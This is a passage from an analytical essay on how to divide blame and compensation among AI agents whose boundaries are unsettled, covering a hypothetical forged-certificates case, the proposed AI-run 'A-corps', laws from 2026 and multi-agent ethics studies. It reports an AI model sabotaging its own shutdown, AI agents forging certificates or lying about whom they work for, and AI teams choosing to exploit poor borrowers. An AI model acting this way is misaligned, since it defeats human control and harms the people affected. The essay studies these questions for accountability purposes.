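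This approach means accepting a judgment only if it is true under every admissible division. For money, it means charging each party its *minimum share*, the smallest share it has under any admissible division. Investigators could also apply the approach to components by looking for those that belong to every candidate for the agent that did a particular wrong. These components are the *common core*.

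The treatment of judgments comes from the philosophy of vagueness. *Indeterminacy in Global Warming* proposes using it to assign individuals moral responsibility for collective harms such as climate change. Minimum shares, the common core and the application to rival divisions of an AI organization are extensions worked out for the forged certificates case and do not come from a published scheme.

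### Judgments that are true under every division

The meaning of "child" doesn't fix the day on which a person stops being one, so more research couldn't find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls *supervaluationism* the most respected theory of vagueness. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine argues in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that making a sentence more precise should preserve any truth value it already has. Since a borderline sentence can be made precise in ways that make it true and in ways that make it false, it must have had no truth value before.

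If we put divisions in the place of precise meanings, we get these verdicts:

| Statement | Memory division | Model division | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some agent forged a certificate | True | True | True |
| One agent forged both certificates | False | True | Unsettled |
| The agent that approved the purchase had forged a certificate | True | False | Unsettled |
| A's share is larger than B's | True | True | True |
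| C's share is zero | True | False | Unsettled |
| A and C belong to the same agent | False | False | False |

The first statement is true, but no single agent makes it true under both divisions. The forgers are {A,B} and C under the memory division and {B,C} under the model division. Supervaluationists accept the same pattern for "child". They hold that childhood has a last day, because it has one under every precise meaning of the word, but no day is the last under all of them. Critics find this evasive, because a supervaluationist who asserts that there is such a day will also say, when pressed, that there is no sharp boundary.

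The same complaint may arise in an investigation. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home internet connection, two FBI agents arrive, and it emerges that an AI calling itself Claude authorised one of the proposed routes. We can say that some agent authorised it, but the FBI would want to know whether that agent was one running copy or all the Claudes together.

Bernstein defends verdicts of this kind in *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy*. In one example, any one of fifty doctors could save a patient by pressing a button, and none does. Bernstein thinks a doctor caused the death, but it is indeterminate which one. This seems doubtful, because each doctor's failure passes the NESS test, and we could hold all fifty responsible, just as we would be indignant with all three passersby who left a man under a beam. The certificates case doesn't require us to take a side. It is closer to what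 Bernstein calls semantic indeterminacy, in which the facts are complete but our concepts are too imprecise to select one description of them.

"Agent" might also be ambiguous rather than vague, with one sense based on shared memory and another on shared goals. The philosopher Michael Tye objected that an ambiguous sentence isn't true merely because it would be true on each of its meanings, since someone has to choose a meaning first. Even if Tye is right, investigators can act on a judgment before choosing a sense of "agent" if the judgment would be true whichever sense they chose.

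They do have to use the same division throughout each judgment. If they used the memory division for North's bill and the model division for South's, the companies would owe €1 million for €800,000 of damage. *Subvaluationism*, a rival theory that counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one reading, would support both bills. It would also count the statement that C owes nothing as both true and false.

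C's minimum share is zero, but its share is above zero under the model division. The judgment about C is therefore unsettled, and South can't cite it as a finding in C's favour.

### Minimum shares

Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem when several models fit the same data equally well but explain it differently. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained five neural networks on data from a formula that treats its first two inputs alike. They used Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. Averaged over the five networks, the second input scored 4.65 and the first 3.90, which wrongly suggests that the second matters more. One network, the second most accurate of the five, ranked the first input higher.

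Laberge and colleagues therefore keep only the comparisons on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. In the example, the first two inputs both rank above the third and fourth, but the first two are not ranked against each other. They prove that every comparison kept this way also holds in the averaged rankings, so averaging can add comparisons but never contradicts these. Applying the same rule to the certificates makes A's share larger than B's and C's, and B's at least as large as C's. Averaging the shares makes B's strictly larger than C's, which is false under the model division.

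The minimum shares are 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 0 for C. North owes €400,000, South owes €200,000, and no one owes the remaining €200,000.

This calculation needs no weights, and near-duplicates don't affect it. D, the component that formats dates, moved North's averaged bill by €50,000 but leaves every minimum where it was. Minimum shares are sensitive to extreme divisions instead, because a single one can pull a party's minimum down however many others disagree. It then matters whether we take the minimum for each component or for each company:

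| Admissible divisions | A | B | C | Unassigned, by component | Unassigned, by company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two tied divisions | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| The tied divisions and "all separate" | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | €266,667 | €200,000 |
| All five partitions | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | €400,000 | €200,000 |

In the last row, B's minimum is zero because B pays nothing if A and C form one agent, and C's is zero because C pays nothing if A and B form one agent. But at least one of them pays under every partition, and South always owes at least €200,000. Another of Bernstein's cases has this structure. A soldier named Jane has one bullet left and could save any one of four comrades, but she doesn't shoot, and all four die. Bernstein holds that she is responsible for exactly one death, though not for any particular one. If we asked about each death separately and kept only settled answers,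 we would conclude that she was responsible for none.

In a variant, Jane could also have shot a propane truck and saved two comrades. It is then indeterminate whether she is responsible for one death or two, but she seems responsible for at least one. South is in a similar position in the original case, since it owes either €200,000 or €400,000.

It is therefore better to calculate minimum shares for the parties that will actually pay. Investigators wouldn't need a boundary detector to do this here, because North's share is at least €400,000 and South's is at least €200,000 under every partition of the three components.

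The result is less reassuring with many copies. If South ran ninety-nine forgers, it would owe €8,000 with the forgers counted separately and €400,000 with them grouped by owner. If investigators could exclude neither division, the minimum shares would leave €392,000 unassigned. Adding a division to the list can lower a minimum but never raise it, so both companies gain from doubt about the boundary. Under averaging, one company's gain is always the other's loss, which at least gives one of them a reason to resolve the doubt.

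### The common core may not be an agent

The candidates for having forged B's certificate are {A,B} and {B,C}. They share only B, which is not an agent by itself under either division. B is part of the answer to "who forged this certificate?" whichever division is right, but it may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame. Similarly, we don't blame the hand that signed a forged cheque, even though it is part of every suspect we could describe.

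This problem is common. The core is an agent under some admissible division only if one candidate lies inside all the others. That happens with C's certificate, whose candidates are C alone and {B,C}. Even then, C is an agent under only one of the two divisions.

B may be fit for blame whatever the detector returned, but only if it can judge its options and act on those judgments, as List requires. If it can, the investigators should have admitted a division in which B is an agent. If it can't, appearing in every candidate division doesn't make it fit for blame.

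The core also adds little to what the logs show. They already show that B forged its certificate, so any agent that forged it must contain B. The core is informative only when every division groups B with some other component. If that component drafted B's reports, for instance, an engineer would have good reason to examine both. B isn't an agent, but that doesn't matter for repairs or compensation, since an engineer can retrain B and South can pay for the harm.

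The problem of the many, a philosophical puzzle, suggests another way to maintain that there is a blameworthy agent. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Problem of the Many*). *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (López de Sa, 2014) discusses two solutions by the philosopher David Lewis, using a cat as the example. In the first, exactly one of the candidates is the cat, though it is indeterminate which. In the second, all the candidates are cats, but they are so nearly identical that they are almost one.

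The second solution doesn't work for {A,B} and {B,C}, because they differ in half of their components. The first, supervaluationism, would let us say that exactly one agent forged B's certificate and that it is indeterminate which. McKinnon argues in *Supervaluations and the problem of the many* (2002) that supervaluationism doesn't adequately solve the puzzle, and even if it did, we still wouldn't know which agent to blame.

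Sometimes the candidate divisions don't agree on any verdict about an agent's fault. In the case of the two temperatures, an agent may be at fault under the memory division but none under the model division, so the divisions may not agree even that some agent was at fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because a system can behave in ways that none of its agents does in isolation. If investigators insisted on agreement in such cases, they could not hold any agent responsible for the harm and would have to look at the people who set up the organization.

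### Agreement among most divisions

Requiring every division to agree may seem too strict, since one division with an odd result can rule out a verdict that a thousand others support. A graded version would accept any verdict that holds under most divisions or across a wide range of thresholds, as in Doubrovinski's grading of splits.

*Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) describes consensus clustering, a method network scientists use to summarise many partitions. Researchers count how often each pair of nodes shares a group, group the nodes by those counts, and repeat until the result stops changing. A and B share an agent in one of the two tied divisions, B and C share one in the other, and A and C never do. If a pair must be together in more than half the divisions, all three components end up separate. If half is enough, A joins B and B joins C, so all three become one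 agent. Neither result is one of the divisions we started with. According to the same paper, some nodes may have no clear consensus group. B is such a node.

*Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions* (Peixoto, 2021) shows that standard methods for finding a consensus among partitions can return one where none exists, and can disagree about what it is. Peixoto repeatedly sorted 100 nodes into four groups at random, then applied three such methods to the results. The random partitions had no consensus, but one method put all the nodes in a single group, another returned four groups, and the third returned more groups as the number of partitions grew. On a well-known network of friendships in a karate club, three methods found one group and a fourth found five, although researchers usually describe the club as having two factions.

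Peixoto considers a consensus of divergent partitions as misleading as the average of a population with two separate peaks. Peixoto instead groups similar partitions into *modes* and reports each mode with its relative size. This could give investigators with thousands of candidate divisions a principled way to recognise families of near-duplicates. But a mode's size depends on how many of the sampled partitions fall into it. That may be evidence about a network's structure, but it doesn't make shared memory more important than a shared model for assigning responsibility.

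Detectors also sometimes agree by chance. Three components can be split into a pair and a single component in three ways, so two detectors choosing among these at random would agree a third of the time. *Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks* (2017) tests whether nodes share a group more often than chance would explain, using 1,000 partitions for a map of connections in the human brain. Investigators with two or three detectors have far less evidence for such a test.

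Even agreement well beyond chance wouldn't show that a unit is fit for blame. A script that timestamps messages might count as a separate unit under every division and at every threshold, just because little else resembles it. Two components that worked together for ten minutes to hide a forgery might count as one unit in only a few divisions. Among people, a conspiracy that lasts an afternoon can be guilty even though it is far less established than an innocent mailroom that has run for decades. List's conditions concern judgment, information and control, and none requires an easily detected boundary.

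Stability has some moral relevance because it is unfair to punish someone based on a verdict that changes whenever an analyst adjusts a setting. It is therefore reasonable to require that a verdict be stable before acting on it. Whether a unit lasts over time, as opposed to across thresholds, also matters for deterrence, because a unit that dissolves after each job can't learn from a penalty. These are reasons to be careful about whom we sanction, but they don't show who deserves it.

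### Who covers the remaining €200,000?

One option is to let the remainder lapse. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams imagines someone who remembers every word of a drunken conversation about how to vote but finds that it was a borderline case of promising. A moral theory could hold that the duty to keep promises gives way in borderline cases. Assigning minimum shares similarly cancels whatever part of a debt is unsettled. That favours the debtors at the expense of the victims of the defective part, who have done nothing to deserve the loss.

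Cancelling the debt also contradicts a settled judgment. North owes the last €200,000 under the memory division and South owes it under the model division, so one of the two companies owes it either way. There is therefore no gap of the kind Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void. Investigators who accept only judgments that hold under every division should accept that the victims are entitled to the full €800,000.

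Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make full allocation one of four requirements for assigning responsibility to individual agents. The other three are that an agent must have contributed causally, that its responsibility can't exceed what it could have predicted, and that someone must bear more than a trivial share. They prove that in their model no scheme can meet all four once the AI agents are sufficiently autonomous and a feedback loop connects a human with an AI. The proof takes the list of agents as given, so it doesn't cover unsettled divisions, but it shows that requiring full allocation can mean giving up at least one of the other requirements. Dropping full allocation seems acceptable for blame, which needn't add up to a fixed total, but for compensation it leaves a loss that someone has to bear.

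People usually hold a machine's operator responsible, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes, so the operator might cover the remainder. But North operates A, and South operates B and C. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests company law as a model for groups of agents, because it places liability on the firm as a single legal entity. That works if one firm owns every component. With two firms, each way of charging them for the remainder gives the same bills as a method that the investigators could have used from the start:

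| Who covers the remaining €200,000 | North pays | South pays | Same bills as |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | €600,000 | €200,000 | Memory division |
| South | €400,000 | €400,000 | Model division |
| Half each | €500,000 | €300,000 | Averaging with equal weights |
| Each in proportion to its minimum share | €533,333 | €266,667 | Counting A, B and C separately |
| An insurance fund | €400,000 | €200,000 | None of these |

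Naming one company as the operator therefore implicitly decides the boundary dispute. This may be justified if North and South agreed beforehand who would count as the operator, but a court that chose afterwards would need to argue for its choice.

An insurance fund avoids the dispute by bringing in outside money. If 1,000 companies joined and ten such accidents happened each year, each company would contribute €2,000 a year. A fund could also pay when no operator can be found, which *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* predicts will happen if autonomous agents spread through the economy with no responsible entity behind them. However, North and South would together pay less when their division was unsettled (€600,000) than when it was clear (€800,000). To avoid rewarding unclear divisions, the fund could charge more to companies that link their components across company boundaries, as North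 and South did by letting B write to A's memory.

Holding each company liable for the full loss, which Tibebu and Shemtaga cite as a legal precedent for sharing accountability, protects the victims without a fund as long as one company can pay. North and South would still have to divide the cost between them, but neither could use the unsettled boundary to dispute its minimum share. North could pay its €400,000 and South its €200,000 immediately, and they would argue only about the rest.

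## Giving AI organizations their boundaries by law

North and South would have much less to argue about if the law had specified in advance whose act each forgery was. A legislature could require every AI agent that deals with the public to use a registered name, and treat everything an AI does under that name as the act of one party. Courts would then no longer need to choose between the memory division and the model division. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar system, in which the registered party is a new kind of company run by AIs. They also claim that these companies would come to behave like agents with coherent goals, so the legal boundary would roughly match the real one.

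### Anna and Betty

Thin identity ties an AI's act to a human principal, much as banks' "know your customer" rules tie payments to identifiable people. Arbel and colleagues also want thick identity, which would identify lasting, coherent AI units, so that a penalty falls on the unit whose behaviour it is meant to change.

Arbel and colleagues begin their argument for thick identity with a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law may hold Walmart liable if it could have prevented the killings, but often only the employee knew of the plan, and the employee could have prevented the killings by not committing them. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents are often in the employee's position. When someone asks an agent to plan a poetry reading, its goals come from its training data, two kinds of training reward, the provider's instructions, the user's request and its surroundings.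 No human knows exactly what those goals are or checks every decision. A penalty that makes it harder for the agent to reach its goals may therefore work better than a penalty on a careful owner.

But the penalty has to fall on the right agent. In one hypothetical, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. In a second version, each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, so Anna confesses to whatever Betty did, or gives her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter the twins, the law must treat them as two agents in the first version and as one in the second.

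If B and C each care only about finishing their own vetting job, penalizing C won't deter B, even though they are copies. If both care only that suppliers get approved, suspending one of them may change little. Neither shared memory nor a shared model directly shows which of these goals they have.

Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research as evidence that some models care about their copies. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction to allow shutdown referred to "the machine" instead of the model. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. This is weak evidence, since a small change in wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons.

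### A company run by AIs

The proposed company is an *algorithmic corporation*, or *A-corp*. It can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. AIs run it, and humans own it and must disclose their ownership.

The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, and the manager uses it to issue tokens with narrower powers than its own. If the manager starts seventeen copies of itself, it might let one inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A public registry holds the matching public key and can also list what each AI may do, so a bank can check in a fraction of a second that a payment is genuine and authorised. Browsers already verify websites in a similar way.

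An act is legally the A-corp's own if, and only if, it carries the A-corp's certificate. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp can't, because the law recognises no separate employee inside it.

Unlike a division into agents, this system sorts acts rather than components. Suppose North runs A through one A-corp and South runs B and C through another. The forgeries carry the certificate of South's A-corp, and the approval carries the certificate of North's. If B writes to A's memory with a token from North's A-corp, those entries are acts of North's A-corp, even though B otherwise works for South's. B can work for both because each act has only one certificate. It also doesn't matter whether B was still linked to A's memory when A approved the purchase. If a court grouped the acts by certificate and applied the Owen value, each A-corp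 would owe €400,000, as under the model division.

If North and South had instead set up one A-corp together, it would owe the whole €800,000, however many agents it contained. But if it had only €300,000 in assets, the victims would be €500,000 short unless a court pierced the corporate veil or found the owners themselves at fault.

The certificates are less useful when an AI doesn't need to show one. B, for example, could email a forged document without signing it on anyone's behalf. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough. A pedestrian can't check an AI-driven car's credentials before a collision, some AIs will lie about who they work for, and some customers prefer not to know. They would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to register and businesses to check credentials, perhaps starting with high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.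 This would make anonymous dealing harder, but investigators would still need other evidence to link an unsigned forgery to an A-corp.

### From scarce resources to coherent goals

Registration by itself provides only thin identity. The argument that A-corps would also provide thick identity has six steps:

1. AI agents act to bring about goals and adjust when they meet obstacles.
2. Whatever its goals, an agent needs resources, above all computing power, without which it can't run.
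3. A-corps are how agents will hold and use those resources.
4. An AI with broad permissions can spend an A-corp's assets or expose them to lawsuits, and the manager has no legal way to undo this.
5. A manager will therefore give broad permissions only to AIs that it is confident share its goals.
6. Some managers will misjudge this. Their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects and fail, so the survivors will tend to be those with coherent goals.

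If all six steps hold, the surviving A-corps behave like single agents. They also have a reason to obey the law, because paying damages leaves them with less to spend on their goals.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the first copy controls an A-corp, it might let the second look up car services to the airport, then book a car, and later do more if it proves reliable. The second might accept these terms because it can't book anything without an A-corp. Human founders similarly share control with partners they trust and give new employees limited authority.

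This argument is attractive because nobody outside the A-corp has to infer the boundary from memory, behaviour or a causal model, as a boundary detector must. The AIs sort themselves, and they may know their own goals better than any investigator does.

The third step, however, would be true only if the law made it true, because an AI that runs on its owner's ordinary cloud account already has computing power without an A-corp. The sixth step is also weaker than it seems, because an owner with enough money can keep a badly organized A-corp going for years. And even if incoherent A-corps fail, a coherent goal may be harmful. An A-corp that consistently cheats its customers and rarely gets caught could do very well.

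### Short jobs, small assets and twin companies

The argument is weaker for agents that don't last. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home internet connection, small models probe nearby routers and no longer exist when the FBI arrives three months later, so a fine would take nothing from them. Arbel and colleagues answer that the A-corp persists and its manager will still need the money, so the manager has a reason to supervise the models.

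This works only if the manager lasts too. Someone could set up an A-corp for a single job, with a manager that stops running when the job is done. No AI inside it would then have a use for any leftover money, and an A-corp that closes after a week may not exist long enough to fail through bad management. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring each A-corp to keep its assets in place until the deadline for claims has passed.

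A-corps that own or fund other A-corps cause a different problem. Suppose one person owns two A-corps, both run by copies of one model that care only that the vetting business does well. The first A-corp issues the risky certificates and owns €10,000, while the second owns the computers and €2 million. If a court takes the first one's €10,000, the second can pay for a replacement A-corp. These A-corps are like Anna and Betty in the second version, but the registry lists them as separate companies.

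Arbel and colleagues consider the worry that AIs will create a new A-corp for every running copy. They reply that registering and funding each one costs money and that having so many would get in the way of the work, and they note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But an owner can limit what a victim can collect with far fewer companies. William Carlton held shares in only ten taxi companies. A court could presume that A-corps with the same owner form one unit, as EU competition law does for a parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries. The boundary would then depend on ownership, and the registry would mainly show who the owners are.

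An A-corp with few assets also has little reason to be careful. Suppose a supplier check costs €5,000 and removes a 1% chance of €800,000 of damage. The check is worth making, because it prevents €8,000 of damage on average. But an A-corp with only €20,000 can lose at most €20,000, so skipping the check saves it €5,000 and costs it €200 on average. The check would pay for itself only if the A-corp had more than €500,000 of its own money at risk. A-corps that skip checks would have lower costs than careful ones, so competition could favour them until something went wrong, and their owners could then start again.

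Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability for the owners, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They point out that owners would still lose their investment and that courts could hold them personally liable if an A-corp had too little capital. They are also open to unlimited liability if experience shows that owners should pay more. Compulsory insurance in proportion to the risk might be a better first step, since it would provide money for victims and give insurers a reason to ask about supplier checks.

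The most basic difficulty is that an AI may not care whether the A-corp loses money. If its only goal is to finish today's task, it may spend everything on that task and ignore a lawsuit that would come next year. The AI also has no right to keep the money. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner with different goals might take the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. They think an owner might instead let the AIs of a successful A-corp use some of its assets for their own purposes, as a kind of salary. But an AI that expects the owner to take everything has much less reason to protect the assets.

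They also argue that penalties can work on an AI that feels no pain or fear, as long as it recognises that it can't reach its goals without resources. This is a good reply to critics who think penalties require those feelings, but it doesn't cover an AI that will reach its goal before the penalty arrives. They offer sceptics an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. Such a test can show that models take account of penalties they are told about, but not that a group of AIs would protect a company's money for months.

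They suggest training AIs as part of an A-corp and rewarding them for the whole A-corp's performance. This might produce AIs that care about the A-corp's losses, but the coherent goals would then come largely from training and much less from the scarcity of resources.

Some critics worry more broadly that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gather money in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways, and that a legal route to them makes breaking the law less tempting. They add that other A-corps would profit from a stable legal order and so have a reason to defend it, and that if A-corps came to own much of the economy, governments could tax them and redistribute the money. These replies assume that governments would still be strong enough to seize assets and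 collect taxes, which is part of what the critics doubt.

### Holding only people and companies responsible

Other scholars see no need to count AI agents. The legal scholar Jack Balkin wrote in 2015 that the key question for the law is how to divide rights and duties among people when robots and AI systems do good or cause injuries. Ian Ayres and Balkin later described AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They would judge the people and companies that use these programs by objective standards such as reasonable care, so that nobody escapes liability because a program had no intentions. According to Arbel and colleagues, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl (not the Riedl who studied the number-guessing groups) argue that existing technical and commercial systems already restrain AI agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy the agents.

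Under this view, North and South are the only possible defendants in the forged certificates case. Both can pay, and neither can pass its debt to {A,B} or {B,C}. The victims don't have to prove how many agents there were. If the law made companies strictly liable for their AI components, the victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness either.

It leaves open which company was negligent. North may have been careless in letting A approve parts without checking their certificates, and South in not testing how B and C behaved under pressure. The memory link is harder to assess. If North gave B more access than it needed, the fault is North's, but if B got around a restriction that South had promised to respect, the fault may be South's. To decide, a court has to know which component did what, who ran it and what that company could have foreseen. These are questions of thin identity, so the court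 doesn't have to settle the division into agents, just as it doesn't for a parent company's direct liability.

If reasonable care requires an independent review of each purchase, the court can ask whether an error in A was likely to affect B's review as well, without first deciding whether A and B are separate agents. An agent can't independently review itself, but an error in A may be likely to affect B's review even if everyone agrees that the two are separate.

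The comparison with Walmart is also imperfect, because Walmart can't rewrite an employee's goals. South can retrain B and C, replace them or limit what they can do, and if it is liable for every forgery, it has a reason to do so even when no single failure was careless. Arbel and colleagues would reply that training doesn't reliably produce the goals people want, and that checking every decision would cost more than the agent is worth. Both points are true, but strict liability would still encourage companies to use risky agents less often or develop better ways of controlling them.

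An A-corp might even leave victims worse off when the company behind it can pay. Victims with a valid claim can reach all of North's assets if North runs A itself, but usually only €50,000 if North runs A through an A-corp that holds that amount. The A-corp is more useful when an AI acts for many people or controls money that no single company would otherwise have to use to pay claims. It is least useful when the people behind an AI are unknown, since they are unlikely to have registered it.

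### Duties and identifiers without a new company

The main obstacle to holding North or South vicariously liable is that B can't legally commit a wrong. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them any rights. B could then breach a duty not to forge documents, and a court could hold its principal liable for the breach, as courts hold employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work.

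Alternatively, a court could pretend that an AI is human and say it broke the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe accepts that this would be easier to introduce and matches how people talk, since we can ask whether the King of England acted lawfully even if nobody can prosecute him. But O'Keefe expects the comparison to fail as AI agents do things that humans can't, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memories or dealing with hundreds of people at once. It also can't work for laws written only for AIs, because no human could break them.

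Duties alone don't determine who has them. O'Keefe notes that courts may need a doctrine for when several instances of the same or similar models count as one actor. Suppose a safety rule requires two AI agents to vet each supplier independently. South has complied only if B and C count as two. The rule is meant to catch errors, and copies are likely to make the same errors, so a court should count them as one for this purpose. It might count them as two under a rule that limits how many suppliers one agent may vet in a day. O'Keefe's approach leaves it to courts to develop such answers.

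A more modest proposal is to label AI systems. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances, such as one chat session, with information that other parties could look up. An investigator could use an identifier to find out who runs a system, and a customer could check whether it has a safety certificate. Arbel and colleagues count this among the proposals that could provide thin identity but not thick. If A, B and C each had an identifier, anyone could find out that North ran A and South ran the other two, but the tie between the two divisions would remain. Still, a victim may need only the identifiers to decide which company to sue, and they don't require a new kind of company.

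Duties and labels don't help much if an AI has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. It suggests a solution from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owner doesn't appear. A court could similarly seize an AI's money or "arrest" its software. Seizing the money could compensate victims without anyone having to define the agent. Arresting the software is harder because an AI, unlike a ship, can be in many places at once, so the court would have to decide which copies its order covered.

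### Statutes and bills in December 2026

California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The rule is in a section of the Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, that the legislature added through a bill called AB 316. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

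The statute doesn't make anyone liable automatically, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* explains that California already held people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Labour unions supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it. If Californian law applied to the forged certificates, South couldn't escape liability by saying that B and C acted on their own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the forgeries, or that North was more at fault for not checking them.

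Applying the statute also doesn't require deciding how many agents there are. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That could describe B, {B,C} or the whole organization, and the defence is unavailable in each case. If California recognised A-corps, however, one might count as another "entity" whose fault a company could point to. The company could then shift part of the blame to an A-corp with few assets, bringing back some of the evasion the statute was meant to prevent.

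The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its manufacturer was careless. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable and leaves what they can recover from one another to national law.

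Suppose a household robot contains defective software from two companies and injures its owner. The owner can claim the full amount from either company without showing whether the robot contains one agent or two. The owner must normally prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it, provided the owner shows that it is likely. The Directive would probably not help in the forged certificates case, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

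Argentina's government has proposed something closer to an A-corp. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to amend the country's companies law, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Convergencia Latina reports that the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators the bill would create two forms of company. One is an automated company, a type of corporation managed by software or robots. The other is a decentralized autonomous organization managed by AI, which could hire humans for specific tasks. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that human shareholders would be optional, but a human would still have to answer for the company's debts.

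In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib criticise the bill. It would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. They support the bill's rule that the company be liable with its assets for harm done by its AI agents. But they object that the bill contains no registry of AI credentials, no digital keys and no duty to disclose the real owners, so a victim may be unable to find out which company's agents caused the harm.

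The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes the idea more generally. In June he warned that legal status would give companies run by non-human agents an all-purpose key, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents are entering the economy anyway, and that it is better for them to do so under registered names, with credentials the state can revoke. This addresses concerns about anonymity better than concerns about power, because a registered company can still become too influential for a government to close, as some human-run companies arguably have.

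The bill is not yet law as of the latest reports, from August 2026. The governing party revived the Senate committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, after several weeks of objections, the government decided to change the bill, and the main change would concern automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). A separate bill in the Chamber of Deputies, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina), would combine automated companies with human responsibility and the identification of their real owners. That would supply part of the thin identity missing from the government's bill. Neither bill would show whether the AIs inside an automated company form one agent or several, but a victim who could name the company and its owners would at least know whom to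 sue.

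## Auditing an AI organization without a settled list of agents

A victim who knows which company to sue may still not know what went wrong, and the company may not know either. Auditors can investigate after an AI organization has caused harm, or check what could go wrong before it goes into use. Testing each agent and adding up the results requires a list of agents. Even with an agreed list, the results can be misleading, because a group may fail a test that each of its members would pass.

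### One agent or a team of them

Shen and colleagues compared single agents with AI organizations on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten tasks, a team of consultants had to write a proposal, in scenarios based on large enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from lending, and its most profitable customers included poor households that paid late fees and kept refinancing. In the other two tasks, a software team had to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

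A single agent running on the same model did the same tasks. For the proposals, it also received a list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them, so that the roles alone wouldn't explain any difference.

The software tasks had numerical scores. The news recommender's business score was the total number of views for its top 50 articles, and its ethics score depended on how many of those articles were misinformation. The sepsis system's scores were based on the average cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases it missed. Seven language models judged the proposals. They scored business value with a rubric from consulting competitions, and ethics on a seven-point scale with a rubric adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

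With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations did better than single agents on business but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics across the ten consultancy tasks. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned top marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed the refusals. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent advising the bank declined to target poor borrowers and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. The organization planned to find customers in low-income postcodes and offer them automatic refinancing.

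Language models may be poor judges of ethics, so the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers rated single agents' proposals 0.72 on average and organizations' proposals 0.38. The model judges gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Both groups rated the single agents' proposals higher, but the crowdworkers did so by a smaller margin. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how often raters would have agreed.

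The gap was not the same for every model. Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent, nearly closed it in two settings and left it unchanged in the third:

| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 (0 to 1) | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |

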